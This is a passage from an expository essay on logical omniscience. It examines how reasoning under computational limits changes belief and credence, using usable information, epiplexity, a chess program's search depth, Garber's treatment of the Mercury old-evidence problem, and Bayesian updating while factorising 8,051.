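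The inequality is a theorem, but it describes an observer with unlimited computing power. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains when the observer uses the correct probability of X for each value of Y, however much work that probability takes to find. In practice, an observer who can't factorise 8,051 doesn't have the 0.72 bits.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the best possible prediction with the best prediction that a particular observer can make. They begin with a set V of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. Each rule f takes the data and returns probabilities for X. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected penalty that any rule in V achieves, where a rule pays more for giving a low probability to the truth:

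H_V(X | Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[Y](X)]

Usable information is the improvement over the best prediction the observer can make without the data:

I_V(Y → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X | Y)

Suppose an observer can check only whether a number is odd or even. For this observer, the envelope contains 0.24 usable bits about X. A faster machine then replaces each composite number with 0 and each prime with 1. The observer can still check only for odd and even, but that now identifies every prime, so the usable information rises to 0.72 bits. The Shannon information is 0.72 bits both before and after the replacement.

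Xu and colleagues use encryption as their main example. An encrypted message has as much Shannon information about its subject as the plain text, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. It has almost no usable information for an ordinary reader or a language-processing program until someone decrypts it. Usable information can also depend on which quantity is being inferred from which. Multiplying 83 by 97 takes one step, while recovering the factors from 8,051 took the system twenty-three divisions. Modern cryptography relies on much larger differences of this kind.

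Xu and colleagues conclude that computation can create usable information, in violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues instead that processing only makes existing information more usable, so it doesn't violate the inequality. I think this description is better, because the inequality still holds for Shannon information, and usable information is a different quantity that need not obey it. If V contains every possible rule, the two quantities are equal and processing can't increase usable information. *Conditional probing* (2021) adds that in that case no reversible re-encoding of the data is more useful than another, so decrypting a message wouldn't make it more useful.

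Average usable information can't be negative, because Xu and colleagues require that the observer always be able to ignore the data. But *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the corresponding measure for a single instance can fall below zero, meaning the model would have predicted that instance better without the input.

Finzi and colleagues also point out that the set V limits the work of using a prediction rule but not of finding it. V may include a short, fast rule that no one could discover with the time and data available, and the observer then gets credit for information it can't use.

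### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues' own measure, epiplexity, puts a single limit on both kinds of work when they estimate it by training models. It also separates the structure that an observer can learn from data from what merely looks random to that observer. Let D be the data and T a limit on computing time. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to D and generate samples within the limit, choose the one that minimises

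|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(D)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. The other term is the expected number of bits needed to specify the data once one has the program. If P* is the best program, then

- epiplexity is S_T(D) = |P*|, the length of the program;
- time-bounded entropy is H_T(D) = E[log₂ 1/P*(D)], the part that stays unpredictable.

A sequence that alternates 0 and 1 has low time-bounded entropy and low epiplexity, because a tiny program predicts it. Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, since no program can do better than giving each side a probability of one half. The output of a good pseudorandom generator looks like coin flips to an observer without the seed. If the generator stretches a k-bit seed into n bits, the Shannon entropy is still k, but the time-bounded entropy is close to n. The computation has created apparent randomness but almost no structure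 to learn.

To see when computation also creates structure, Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes step by step. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. They started from random rows of 64 cells, applied one rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Each dataset had 100 million tokens, the small units in which a language model processes data.

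Rule 15 produces a periodic pattern that the models quickly learned to predict, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30 the models made no progress, and the data showed high entropy and no epiplexity. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly with more computing power, and epiplexity was high. In all three cases the first row determines the last, so an observer who knew the rule and had unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty about the last row. The three rules are equally short and take equally long to run, but they gave the models very different amounts to learn.

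Another experiment with rule 54 shows how much the result depends on the observer. One model predicted the last row directly, while another wrote out the rows in between, much as a language model writes a chain of thought. With little computing power, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose as it learned more about the patterns that move and collide in the rows. Above a certain level of computing power, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. The researchers think it had learned to apply the rule itself, which takes only a short program. A system with enough computing power to work through every step may need to learn less structure than one that relies on shortcuts, although the researchers expect this to be rare with natural data.

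In practice no one can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity from neural networks. Their quicker method adds up how far the model's error during training exceeds its final error. They acknowledge that this method isn't rigorous. Its estimates are typically several times larger than those of their more careful method, which takes two to ten times as long. The two methods usually rank datasets in a similar order, but nothing guarantees this. The researchers also prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, assuming that certain functions are hard to reverse, but the proof guarantees only very slow growth, far below what they estimate for some natural data.

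Epiplexity measures the amount of structure and not its content, which is its most important limit for judging a change of belief. Finzi and colleagues stress that a model trained on data with high epiplexity may learn a great deal that is irrelevant to the task at hand. The measure also doesn't distinguish true patterns from false ones. A model trained on a table of primes with a complicated systematic error could learn the error along with the arithmetic, and both would add to the measured epiplexity.

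## Whether the system believed the conclusion all along

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy how long the side of a square must be for its area to be 8, twice the area of a square with side 2. The boy guesses 4, which gives 16, and then 3, which gives 9. Socrates suggests the diagonal of the smaller square, and the boy agrees that this works. Since the boy gave all the answers himself, Socrates concludes that he had the true notions in him from the start. In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, Parikh (2007) points out that if the boy already believed the answer, he did not need a deduction, yet Socrates had to lead him through one.

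The system that changed its answer about 8,051 raises the same question. Its conclusion followed from rules of arithmetic it already accepted, so the conclusion was an implicit belief, meaning something that follows from an agent's stored beliefs, whether or not the agent has worked it out. An explicit belief is one the agent actively holds to be true. Few would deny that the system gained an explicit belief when it found the factor 83. The dispute is about whether an implicit belief counts as a belief.

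### The argument that thinking changes no belief

The case for Socrates's side rests on two premises:

1. To believe something is to take the world to be one way rather than another, and so to rule out some of the ways the world might be.
2. A necessary truth, such as "8,051 is not prime", holds in every way the world might be, so it rules out none of them.

A system that works out a necessary truth therefore rules out nothing that it had left open, and so it gains no belief.

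The first premise fits what the philosopher Robert Stalnaker calls the pragmatic picture. On this picture, a person who believes something is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if that belief and their other beliefs were true. For example, people who believe that it is raining and want to stay dry take an umbrella. Frank Ramsey, whom Parikh quotes, thought that even a chicken could believe that a certain kind of caterpillar is poisonous, in the sense that it stops eating them after a bad experience. The chicken behaves as if the caterpillars will make it ill, even though it has no sentence to store.

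Jago (2006), in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, objects that if beliefs only divide up possible worlds, then believing Fermat's Last Theorem is the same as believing that 1 + 1 = 2, because both are true in every world. One could instead treat what people believe as structured, with parts like those of a sentence. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* follows the philosopher Daniel Greco in replying that this doesn't block the argument. If B follows from A, then actions that suit the worlds where A is true also suit worlds where B is true. On the pragmatic picture, an agent that acts this way therefore believes B, whether or not what it believes is structured.

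The second premise fails if we add impossible worlds, including some in which 8,051 is prime, which finding the factor 83 would then rule out. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, doubts that this describes what happens when people overlook something. He imagines making a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. If he gave some credence to an impossible situation in which the move was safe, it could be one in which his opponent couldn't move the bishop or one in which he could ignore the threat, but neither seems right to him. It is also unclear which actions would succeed in an impossible world, so the pragmatic picture offers little help in deciding what an agent believes about such a world.

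The step from the premises to the conclusion is weaker than either premise. Suppose the system's credence that 8,051 is prime is still 0.11, and it pays £1 for a ticket worth £20 if the number is prime. It loses the pound in every possible world, so by the pragmatic picture's standard it doesn't act as if it believes that 8,051 is composite. But the rules of arithmetic also hold in every possible world, so by the same standard it doesn't believe the rules either, although it uses them in every division. One way to avoid this result is to accept both premises and add that an agent believes something only if it can also use it.

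### A program that misses a checkmate

A chess program is a good test case because its engineers know what it stores and how far ahead it looks. Suppose it plays White. Its king is on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and its rooks are on a1 and d1. Black's king is on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and its rooks are on e7 and e8. Black also has an undefended pawn on d6, which White can take with the rook on d1.

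If White takes the pawn, Black checks by moving a rook to e1. White's only legal reply is to capture that rook with the rook on a1. Black's other rook then recaptures on e1, which is checkmate.

The program's search depth is the number of moves it looks ahead, counting each side's moves separately. At depth 2 it considers each of its own moves and each reply, counts the pieces and takes the pawn. The checkmate is the fourth move in the sequence, so at depth 6 the program finds it and plays something else, such as moving the h-pawn to give its king a way out. The program receives no new information between the two searches, and the rules and the position determined the checkmate from the start.

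### Stalnaker on stored sentences

One might say that the program did not believe in the mate at depth 2 because it had not stored it. On this view, the mind is a belief box, a store of sentences, and an agent believes exactly the sentences in it. The program's box contains the rules and the position, but not "taking the pawn allows checkmate".

Storage is a poor test of belief, since an agent can seem to believe something it has never stored. Most people can say at once that Copenhagen is north of Rome. Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, note that such people will also say they have known it for a long time, even if they never considered the question. An agent can also fail to use something it has stored. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, describe two people trying to complete a six-letter word that ends in MT. Both can spell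 "dreamt", but only one of them thinks of it. Stalnaker concluded that access to information matters more than the form in which an agent stores it.

A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so he still had to explain what people are ignorant of when they don't know one. He answered that they are ignorant of a fact about a sentence. The numeral "8,051" could have stood for another number, so the sentence "8,051 is prime" is true in some possible worlds. When the system finds the factor 83, it rules those worlds out.

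As an example of such ignorance, Schwarz describes a man walking around in a T-shirt who says he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. The man is sure it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, so his ignorance is about how the Fahrenheit scale works.

But the system already knows how decimal numerals work and what "prime" means. Those facts about language, together with the rules of arithmetic, imply that the sentence is false. If its beliefs include everything that follows from them, it should have known this from the start. In *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, Soysal regards this as the most pressing problem for Stalnaker's answer and responds by combining it with a computational model of belief.

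The chess program may not use sentences at all. For such cases, *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* replaces facts about sentences with facts about a system's internal states. The sum of 1,571 and 1,591 is necessarily even, but it is contingent that the two numbers now in a machine's memory have an even sum, because the machine could have received other numbers. Likewise, the chess program could have had a different position in memory, so it learns a contingent fact at depth 6 when it discovers that the position now in its memory is one in which taking the pawn allows mate. This identifies something for the program to learn, but doesn't explain why it failed to learn it at depth 2, when it had the same position in memory.

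### Beliefs in fragments

The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He held all three beliefs at the same time, but he didn't believe their conjunction, which is plainly inconsistent. By his account, his beliefs were split into overlapping fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations. When he put the fragments together, he changed his mind about both directions.

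Elga and Rayo turn this idea into a theory of decision. They first show why an agent with a single set of credences is hard to describe as competent but limited. A competent agent should respect every obvious entailment, so it should never give a sentence more credence than something that obviously follows from it. In a chain of obvious steps from A₁ to Aₙ, this means

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

where q is the agent's credence. The agent therefore respects the entailment from A₁ to Aₙ too, even if it takes a thousand steps to prove.

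Their solution is an access table, which assigns a separate probability function to each condition in which the agent might have to choose. The stuck crossword solver gives a high probability to the right spelling of "dreamt" when someone mentions the word, and a low one when looking at the blanks. In each condition, the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility according to that condition's probabilities. Competence then requires each obvious step to appear somewhere in the table, but not all in the same row.

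They illustrate reasoning with a bet that Sherlock Holmes's enemy Moriarty offers to Dr Watson. It costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true, where S means "it is sunny" and W means "it is windy":

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

At first Watson thinks the sentence may well be true. He then considers its parts in turn. The first part is true exactly when S is, the middle part denies that S and W are both true, and the last part is true exactly when W is. The whole sentence is therefore a contradiction, so Watson declines.

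At each step Watson learns a contingent fact about how the words "and", "or" and "not" apply to the sentences he is considering. He conditionalizes on that fact in each row of his table, until the probability of Moriarty's sentence reaches 0. Choosing which part to consider next is also a decision with an expected utility, so the theory can explain why it is rational for him to think before he bets.

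The theory has trouble when an agent has all the relevant information in view. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* quotes Soysal's objection that a chess player can have the rules and the board position in a single belief state. Each row of an access table obeys the laws of probability, so a row that contains the rules and the position also contains the checkmate. Schwarz adds that people can often put two or three facts together but not seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that explains this.

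Elga and Rayo can reply to Soysal that the player is attending to the rules without attending to every move they allow. They also deny that a low probability in one row means the agent lacks confidence in the claim. The crossword solver, for example, still knows how to spell "dreamt" while staring at the blanks. In their view, we should credit an agent with a set of beliefs when those beliefs predict roughly the same behaviour as its whole access table.

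The chess program behaves somewhat like a fragmented agent. Given the position after Black's rook check, where the mate is two moves away, the program finds it at depth 2. An access table could have one row for this position and another for the original one. But the program's two-move search limit explains both rows, as well as the rows for all other positions.

### Information without access

Schwarz thinks that people who miss a conclusion often have all the information they need, but not in a form they can act on. He describes explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals

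10a + b = 9a + (a + b)

Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 3. His daughter couldn't have said at any point that one of these facts was new to her. His chess example works the same way. Someone could explain the mate to him by listing the bishop move, his two possible replies and the checkmate that follows each, and he already knew that each of those moves was possible. So in a sense he knew the conclusion, although he couldn't use it when he chose his move.

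*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* defines access more precisely. A system has access to a piece of information, in a given condition and for a given kind of behaviour, if it is disposed to make that behaviour depend on the information. Stalnaker's example is a machine that receives two whole numbers and has a separate component to register whether each is odd or even. The two results together determine whether the sum is even, but the machine can't act on this until engineers add a third component that combines them.

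This third component also shows how a system can lack access to information without its beliefs being fragmented. The machine now gives the same output for two even numbers as for two odd ones, so its behaviour no longer shows whether the first number is even. It can't use that information in any situation, whereas a belief in a fragment is supposed to guide behaviour in at least some situations. Stalnaker accepted that fragmentation doesn't explain every case. A component may register a number but be unable to determine whether it is prime. Combining it with other components that store information wouldn't help, because the machine needs more computation. The system that had not yet factorised 8,051 was in this position.

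The chess program fits this account well. It has the rules and the position in one place, and it misses the mate because it stops too soon. But the account leaves open whether inaccessible information counts as belief. Schwarz grants that in a sense he knew his move allowed checkmate, while *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* denies belief when the agent doesn't behave like a believer. The article acknowledges that it gives no general rule for how much access belief requires. Schwarz is unsure whether a simple theory of access is possible, since information may be hard to retrieve for many unrelated reasons.

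### Belief as what a mechanism answers

Kaplan and Schubert hold that an agent believes only what it can see to be true without conscious effort. Most people believe that 12 is not prime, but have to work out that 97 is prime. The longer someone takes to answer such a question, the less likely they are to say they knew it all along.

In their model, each agent has a belief machine with two operations. TELL gives the machine a sentence and may change its state. ASK puts a sentence to the machine, which must answer yes or no in finite time. The agent believes a sentence exactly when the machine, in its current state, answers yes. The machine may reason before it answers, so an agent can believe that Fido is a dog after learning only that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs.

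An agent may also reason outside its belief machine. If it discovers something new this way and then TELLs the machine the result, Kaplan and Schubert say that its beliefs have changed through reflection. They also require that TELLing a well-behaved machine something it already believes doesn't change what it believes. This suggests a test for the chess program. Suppose engineers store the answer "taking the pawn allows checkmate" where the depth-2 program can look it up. Its answer about the pawn changes, so it did not already believe that the capture allowed mate.

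However, the result of this test depends on which part of the program counts as the belief machine. If ASK triggers a search to depth 6, the program already believed there was a mate before it searched, because it would have answered yes. Kaplan and Schubert intend the machine to cover only inferences that an agent makes easily and automatically. Conscious effort roughly marks that boundary for a person, but a chess program uses the same procedure at both depths. Kaplan and Schubert's formal requirement that the machine answer in finite time doesn't set a boundary either, since it allows searches of any finite length.

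### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a strategy for predicting what an agent will do. We assume the agent is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, an agent has a belief if this strategy predicts its behaviour successfully. The chess program has the rules and the position, and its purpose is to win. It ought therefore to believe that taking the pawn allows mate, so we would predict that it will leave the pawn alone, but at depth 2 it takes the pawn.

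Dennett could call this a malfunction. When another critic described a newspaper seller giving the wrong change, Dennett replied that such a slip needs no explanation in terms of beliefs. Jago accepts this reply for slips but not for limited resources. A chess player who runs out of time can explain that he missed a win because he couldn't look far enough ahead. Jago adds that the stance predicts that anyone who knows the basic rules and wants to answer correctly will get near-perfect marks in a first-year logic exam.

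Dennett also says that we should start from perfect rationality and revise downwards as circumstances require. Jago finds no good general method for doing this. One proposal is to discard the beliefs that take the most steps to justify. But a mathematician who has spent months on one theorem may know intricate facts about it and miss simpler ones elsewhere, so no single cut-off fits all of her beliefs. Another proposal is to keep only the beliefs the agent is aware of. Jago replies that a good enough account of awareness could define belief without first assuming a perfect reasoner.

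The revision is easy for the chess program because its search depth gives the cut-off. An engineer can predict its moves by asking what a rational player would do after looking two moves ahead. Jago's objection is stronger for real chess engines, which usually look further ahead along checks and captures than along quiet moves. Such an engine might find this mate at a nominal depth of 2 and miss a quieter one of the same length.

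Jago's own proposal is that we should not ascribe a belief to an agent if its cognitive limits would prevent it from assenting to that belief. An agent believes at least what it explicitly judges to be true, and at most what it is committed to, in a sense of commitment much like Levi's. The depth-2 program can't assent to the claim about the mate within its limit, so on this view it doesn't believe the claim.

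### What the views predict about the chess program

Suppose the program can also answer questions and take bets on whether the capture allows mate, and that it does both with the same search it uses to choose moves.

| View | Did it believe in the mate at depth 2? | Predicted move, bet and report at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking changes no belief | Yes, implicitly | None, unless implicit beliefs guide action; if they do, the same as the unrevised intentional stance |
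| Stalnaker's ignorance about representations | No; it did not know this fact about the position in its memory | Takes the pawn, bets against mate, reports no mate |
| Elga and Rayo | Not in the row for this position | The same, but it bets on and reports the mate after Black's rook check |
| Schwarz | It had the information but could not use it | Takes the pawn, bets against mate, reports no mate |
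| Kaplan and Schubert | No, if the belief machine searches to depth 2 | Reports no mate; takes the pawn and bets against mate if these follow its answers |
| Intentional stance, unrevised | Yes | Leaves the pawn, bets on mate, reports it |
| Jago | No; it could not assent within its limit | Takes the pawn, bets against mate, reports no mate |

The only views that give wrong predictions are the unrevised intentional stance and the view that implicit beliefs guide action. Most theorists who hold other views agree about what the program stores, computes and does. When one says that it had the belief but couldn't use it, and another says that it had only the information, they disagree about what "belief" means. Ordinary usage doesn't settle this, because people say both "I knew that all along" and "I've just worked it out".

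There is a real disagreement about whether further search is worth anything. Elga and Rayo imagine that Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds, but has left the answer on a note nearby. Standard decision theory treats Watson as already certain of the answer, so it implies that he should not make the small effort of looking at the note. By the same reasoning, the chess program should never spend time on a deeper search. Any theory that helps an engineer choose between depth 2 and depth 6 must allow the program to be uncertain about the mate when it searches only to depth 2, whether or not the theory counts the mate as an implicit belief.

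The views also differ if the program's moves, bets and reports no longer use the same search. Suppose it has one second to choose a move, which is enough to search to depth 2, and a minute to write a report, which is enough to search to depth 6. It takes the pawn and then reports that taking it allows checkmate. Parikh identifies belief states with an agent's choices, including its choices about what to assent to, and notes that what an agent says may not match what it does. Elga and Rayo can give the program a separate row for each task. Kaplan and Schubert's model requires either two belief machines or a decision about which search determines the program's beliefs. Researchers who test language models for beliefs face a similar choice when a model's answers and actions conflict.

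## Treating the result of a calculation as evidence

A chess program has a reason to search deeper only if it can be uncertain about what the search will find. A Bayesian agent can have this uncertainty if it treats calculations like experiments. It assigns a credence to each possible result before it calculates, then conditionalizes on the result it gets. This keeps the Bayesian rule for learning but lets the agent's credence in a logical truth start below 1.

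### Credences that change through calculation

The statistician I. J. Good wrote about probabilities that change through thought alone, which he first called "evolving" and later "dynamic". He applied the idea to computer chess, where a player's probability of winning can change as they analyse a fixed position.

Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, published in 1967, starts with a bet on a remote digit of π. To follow Bayesian theory fully, the bettor would have to compute the digit, even if doing so cost more than the prize. Hacking proposed a weaker theory that lets the bettor stay unsure of the digit.

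His proposal changes one assumption in the Dutch book argument, a standard defence of the laws of probability. According to that argument, credences are irrational if they commit an agent to bets that together lose money in every possible world. With a credence of 0.111 that 8,051 is prime, the system would pay up to £1.11 for a ticket that pays £10 if the number is prime. The ticket is worthless in every logically possible world, so the credence is irrational according to the argument.

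Hacking replaced the logically possible worlds with personally possible ones. As Pettigrew explains it, a world is personally possible for an agent until the agent's experience or reasoning has ruled it out. Before the system tries 83 as a divisor, it has not ruled out the worlds in which 8,051 is prime. The ticket pays in those worlds, so buying it is not a loss in every world that is personally possible for the system.

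On this view, the laws of probability constrain an agent's credences more tightly as the agent works out more of the logic. Pettigrew imagines someone with credences in three sentences, A, B and C, who hasn't noticed that C means "A or B". As far as this person can tell, all eight combinations of true and false are possible, so any credences are allowed, even a higher one in A than in C. Once the person notices what C means, they can rule out four of the combinations. Their credence in C must then be at least as high as their credence in either A or B, and no higher than the sum of the two. If they also learn that A and B can't both be true, their credence in C must equal that sum.

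### Mercury and the problem of old evidence

Philosophers of science met the same issue in cases where an observation that was already known supports a new theory. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that the point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the Sun moves about 43 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, accounts for the difference. He and other physicists took this as strong support for the theory, although the observation was more than fifty years old.

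In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that Bayesians can't explain this. Let H be general relativity and E the observed motion of Mercury. Einstein already knew E, so P(E) = 1. It follows that P(E | H) is also 1, and Bayes' theorem gives

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E) = P(H) × 1 / 1 = P(H)

So conditionalizing on E leaves the credence in H where it was. This is the problem of old evidence.

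Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, splits the problem of old evidence in two. One part concerns people today, who have long accepted both the theory H and the observation E and still regard E as good evidence for H. Garber thinks Bayesians can handle this by asking how much E would have raised the credence in H if nobody had known E. The other part concerns Einstein himself. His confidence actually rose in 1915, and considering what would have happened if he hadn't known about Mercury doesn't explain why.

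Garber's explanation is that Einstein learned in 1915 that his equations implied the motion of Mercury. A logically omniscient physicist would have known this on first writing the equations down, and would have included it in their initial credence. An ordinary physicist who designs a theory to fit an observation also knows about the fit from the start, so the fit gives the theory no further boost. Old evidence raises confidence only when the physicist discovers the fit later, so Garber concluded that Bayesians need an account of logical learning even to explain ordinary empirical science.

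### Garber's entailment sentences

Garber considered two ways for an agent to respond when it learns that A entails B. In the first, which follows Good's idea of evolving probability, the agent sets P(B | A) to 1 and then adjusts its other credences until they obey the laws of probability again. Garber objected that the agent can make this adjustment in many ways, some of which raise its credence in A while others lower it, so this approach gives the agent little guidance.

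He preferred to let the agent conditionalize. For this, "A entails B" has to be a sentence with a credence below 1. Garber gives the agent a limited language for the problem at hand and adds each sentence "A entails B" as an atom, meaning a sentence that the agent's logic treats as having no internal structure. Since the logic can't see inside an atom, the laws of probability don't force its credence to 1 or 0. To connect the atom with its intended meaning, Garber adds a condition:

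P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B")

In words, the agent gives no credence to cases in which A is true, A entails B, and B is false.

Suppose a physicist in 1915 is certain of the observation E and has the following credences before doing the calculation. The numbers are invented.

| | H entails E | H does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| H is false | 0.05 | 0.65 |

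The top right cell covers the possibility that general relativity is true but something else, such as an undiscovered planet, causes Mercury's extra motion. The credence in H starts at 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. The physicist then does the calculation and conditionalizes on "H entails E":

P(H | H entails E) = 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75

The credence in general relativity has risen from 0.30 to 0.75, although the physicist has observed nothing new.

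### Objections to the entailment sentences

The rise depends on the numbers in the table. If the top row had been 0.06 and 0.24, and the bottom row 0.14 and 0.56, the credence in H would have been 0.30 both before and after the calculation. Garber's method shows how a calculation can support a theory, but not why this calculation should have persuaded physicists. In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, proposed more general solutions that also cover theories that explain the evidence without strictly implying it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these newer solutions are either unsound or poorly motivated.

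It is also doubtful that Garber's atoms mean entailment. His condition would hold equally well if the atom meant "if A then B" in the weak sense that rules out only the case of A without B. An agent could also satisfy the condition while being certain that A entails B and that B entails C, yet giving a credence of 0 to the atom "A entails C". In the Mercury case the condition has no effect, because the physicist is certain of E, so P(H and E and X) = P(H and X) for any sentence X. The calculation in the table would be the same if X were "Einstein had eggs for breakfast".

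Pettigrew agrees that an agent may fail to grasp what the atom means, and treats this as a second kind of logical ignorance. To learn the meaning of "H entails E", the agent has to rule out exactly one world, the one in which H and the atom are true and E is false. None of the agent's three sentences describes only that world. The agent could add a sentence that does, but would first have to learn what the new sentence means. So Pettigrew lets the agent rule out worlds directly, rather than by learning a sentence that already has a credence.

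To update in such cases, the agent spreads its credence over the separate worlds to match its existing credences, removes the worlds it has ruled out, and rescales the rest. In one of Pettigrew's examples, an agent has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B". These credences correspond to weights of 2/12 on both being true, 1/12 on A alone, 6/12 on B alone and 3/12 on neither. The agent then learns that A and B aren't both true. The remaining weights add up to 10/12, and dividing by that gives new credences of 1/10 in A, 6/10 in B and 7/10 in "A or B".

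Garber's agent is still omniscient about truth-functional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and the philosopher Ellery Eells objected that even a small language contains extremely complex truths of this kind. One example comes from the prime number 8,053. If it were composite, it would be the product of a number below 128 and a number below 4,096. One can write those two numbers with 7 and 12 binary digits, let a letter stand for each digit, and spell out the multiplication with "and", "or" and "not". The sentence "the product is not 8,053" then becomes a formula with 19 letters that is true in all 524,288 rows of its truth table. Garber's agent must be certain of this formula from the start, even though it may have a credence of 0.11 in the atom "8,053 is prime".

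Skipper and Bjerring conclude that restricting the language misses the main reason people aren't omniscient, which is that they have limited resources for reasoning in whatever language they use. Pettigrew's agent doesn't have to be certain of the formula until it has ruled out the worlds in which it is false. He considers the worry that this only moves the problem, because a sentence might be true in all the remaining worlds without the agent noticing, and replies that an agent can't rule out every world in which a sentence is false without realising that it has done so. That seems doubtful, because the multiplication formula is built from many simple constraints on the digits. An agent could accept these one at a time, ruling out some worlds at each step, without noticing that the product isn't 8,053 in any of the remaining worlds.

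### The number 8,051 as a series of experiments

The method works well when a calculation consists of separate steps with easily described results, as it does for 8,051. The system starts from the density of primes near the number:

P(prime) = 1 / ln(8,051) ≈ 0.111

One number in p is a multiple of p, so before it divides by a prime p, the system gives a credence of 1/p to finding no remainder. Here p is smaller than 8,051, so a prime can't be a multiple of it. All the credence in "prime" therefore lies in the cases where the division leaves a remainder, and conditionalizing on a remainder gives

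P(prime | remainder) = P(prime) / (1 − 1/p)

For the primes 2, 3 and 5, this multiplies the credence by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, raising it from 0.111 to 0.417. The later divisions change it as follows.

| Result so far | Credence that 8,051 is prime |
|---|---|
| No divisions | 0.111 |
| 2, 3 and 5 leave remainders | 0.417 |
| 7 also leaves a remainder | 0.486 |
| 11 also leaves a remainder | 0.535 |
| 13 also leaves a remainder | 0.580 |
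| Every prime up to 79 leaves a remainder | 0.893 |
| 83 leaves no remainder | 0 |

The credence rises twenty-two times in a row and then collapses. It may look as if the system should have seen the collapse coming, or else should have raised its credence earlier, but its credences at each step already allowed for both results. Before it divides by 7, it expects a remainder with probability 6/7, which would raise the credence to 0.486, and no remainder with probability 1/7, which would lower it to 0. The average of the two is its current credence:

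6/7 × 0.486 + 1/7 × 0 = 0.417

This is the martingale property, the condition that the credence an agent expects to have later equals its credence now. It holds whenever an agent plans to conditionalize on one of several results, E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which will occur:

P(E₁) × P(H | E₁) + P(E₂) × P(H | E₂) + … = P(H and E₁) + P(H and E₂) + … = P(H)

An agent with this property can expect its credence to change, but not in a particular direction on average. If it expected a rise, it would already have a reason to be more confident. Outsiders can use this property to check a reasoner without knowing the right answers, and the Martingale Score is one such check for language models.

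### Where the rule of thumb goes wrong

A number below 8,100 that passes all 24 tests, up to the prime 89, is certainly prime. Yet for a number of this size the rule ends at only about 0.91, and for very large numbers it settles near 0.89. The limit follows from a theorem that Franz Mertens proved in 1874. When one multiplies together the factors (1 − 1/p) for all primes up to x, the product is close to e^(−γ) / ln(x), where γ is a constant of about 0.577. For a number N the tests stop at the square root of N, whose logarithm is half that of N. The final credence is therefore about

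(1 / ln N) / (2e^(−γ) / ln N) = e^γ / 2 ≈ 0.89

The mistake is to assume that one in 83 of the remaining numbers is a multiple of 83, however many tests they have already passed. Of the 225 numbers between 7,000 and 9,000 with no prime factor up to 79, 5 are multiples of 83, or one in 45, which is almost twice the assumed rate. A multiple of 83 in this range is 83 times a number between 85 and 108, and it passes the earlier tests if that smaller number is prime. About a fifth of the numbers from 85 to 108 are prime, whereas only about a ninth of all numbers between 7,000 and 9,000 pass the earlier tests. The later tests therefore remove more composites than the rule predicts, so passing them should raise credence that a number is prime by more than the rule prescribes.

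The mistake shows up as a violation of the martingale property. Just before the division by 89, the rule gives a credence of about 0.904 that the number is prime and a credence of 88/89, or about 0.989, that the division will leave a remainder. If the system knows that a remainder would show the number is prime, it expects its credence that the number is prime to average 0.989 after the division, so its present credence of 0.904 is too low by its own standards. The system could correct this by counting how many numbers pass each test, but the counting itself takes computation. Conditionalization is only a rule for updating starting credences, and the agent has to get those from somewhere else, such as a table of primes or a market in which traders bet on mathematical claims.

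### Doubt about the calculation

The final credence of 0 assumes that the system divided correctly. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, imagines proving a theorem T and checking the proof several times. He still would not bet his house against a nickel that the proof is right, because he has made mistakes balancing his checkbook. If he gives any credence to having reached a false conclusion by mistake, he must give at least as much to T being false.

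Christensen rejects the reply that the proof of T also proves that there was no mistake, because a drugged logician like Dr. Smart could say the same.

This doubt also affects ordinary claims. Suppose the system has a credence of 0.999 that 83 × 97 = 8,051, and a credence of 0.3 that it will rain tomorrow. Consider the sentence "83 × 97 is not 8,051, or it will rain tomorrow." The first half is impossible, so the sentence is logically equivalent to "it will rain tomorrow" and should have a credence of 0.3. But because the two halves can't both be true, the sentence's credence should also be the sum of theirs, which is 0.001 + 0.3 = 0.301. The system therefore breaks a law of probability whichever credence it assigns.

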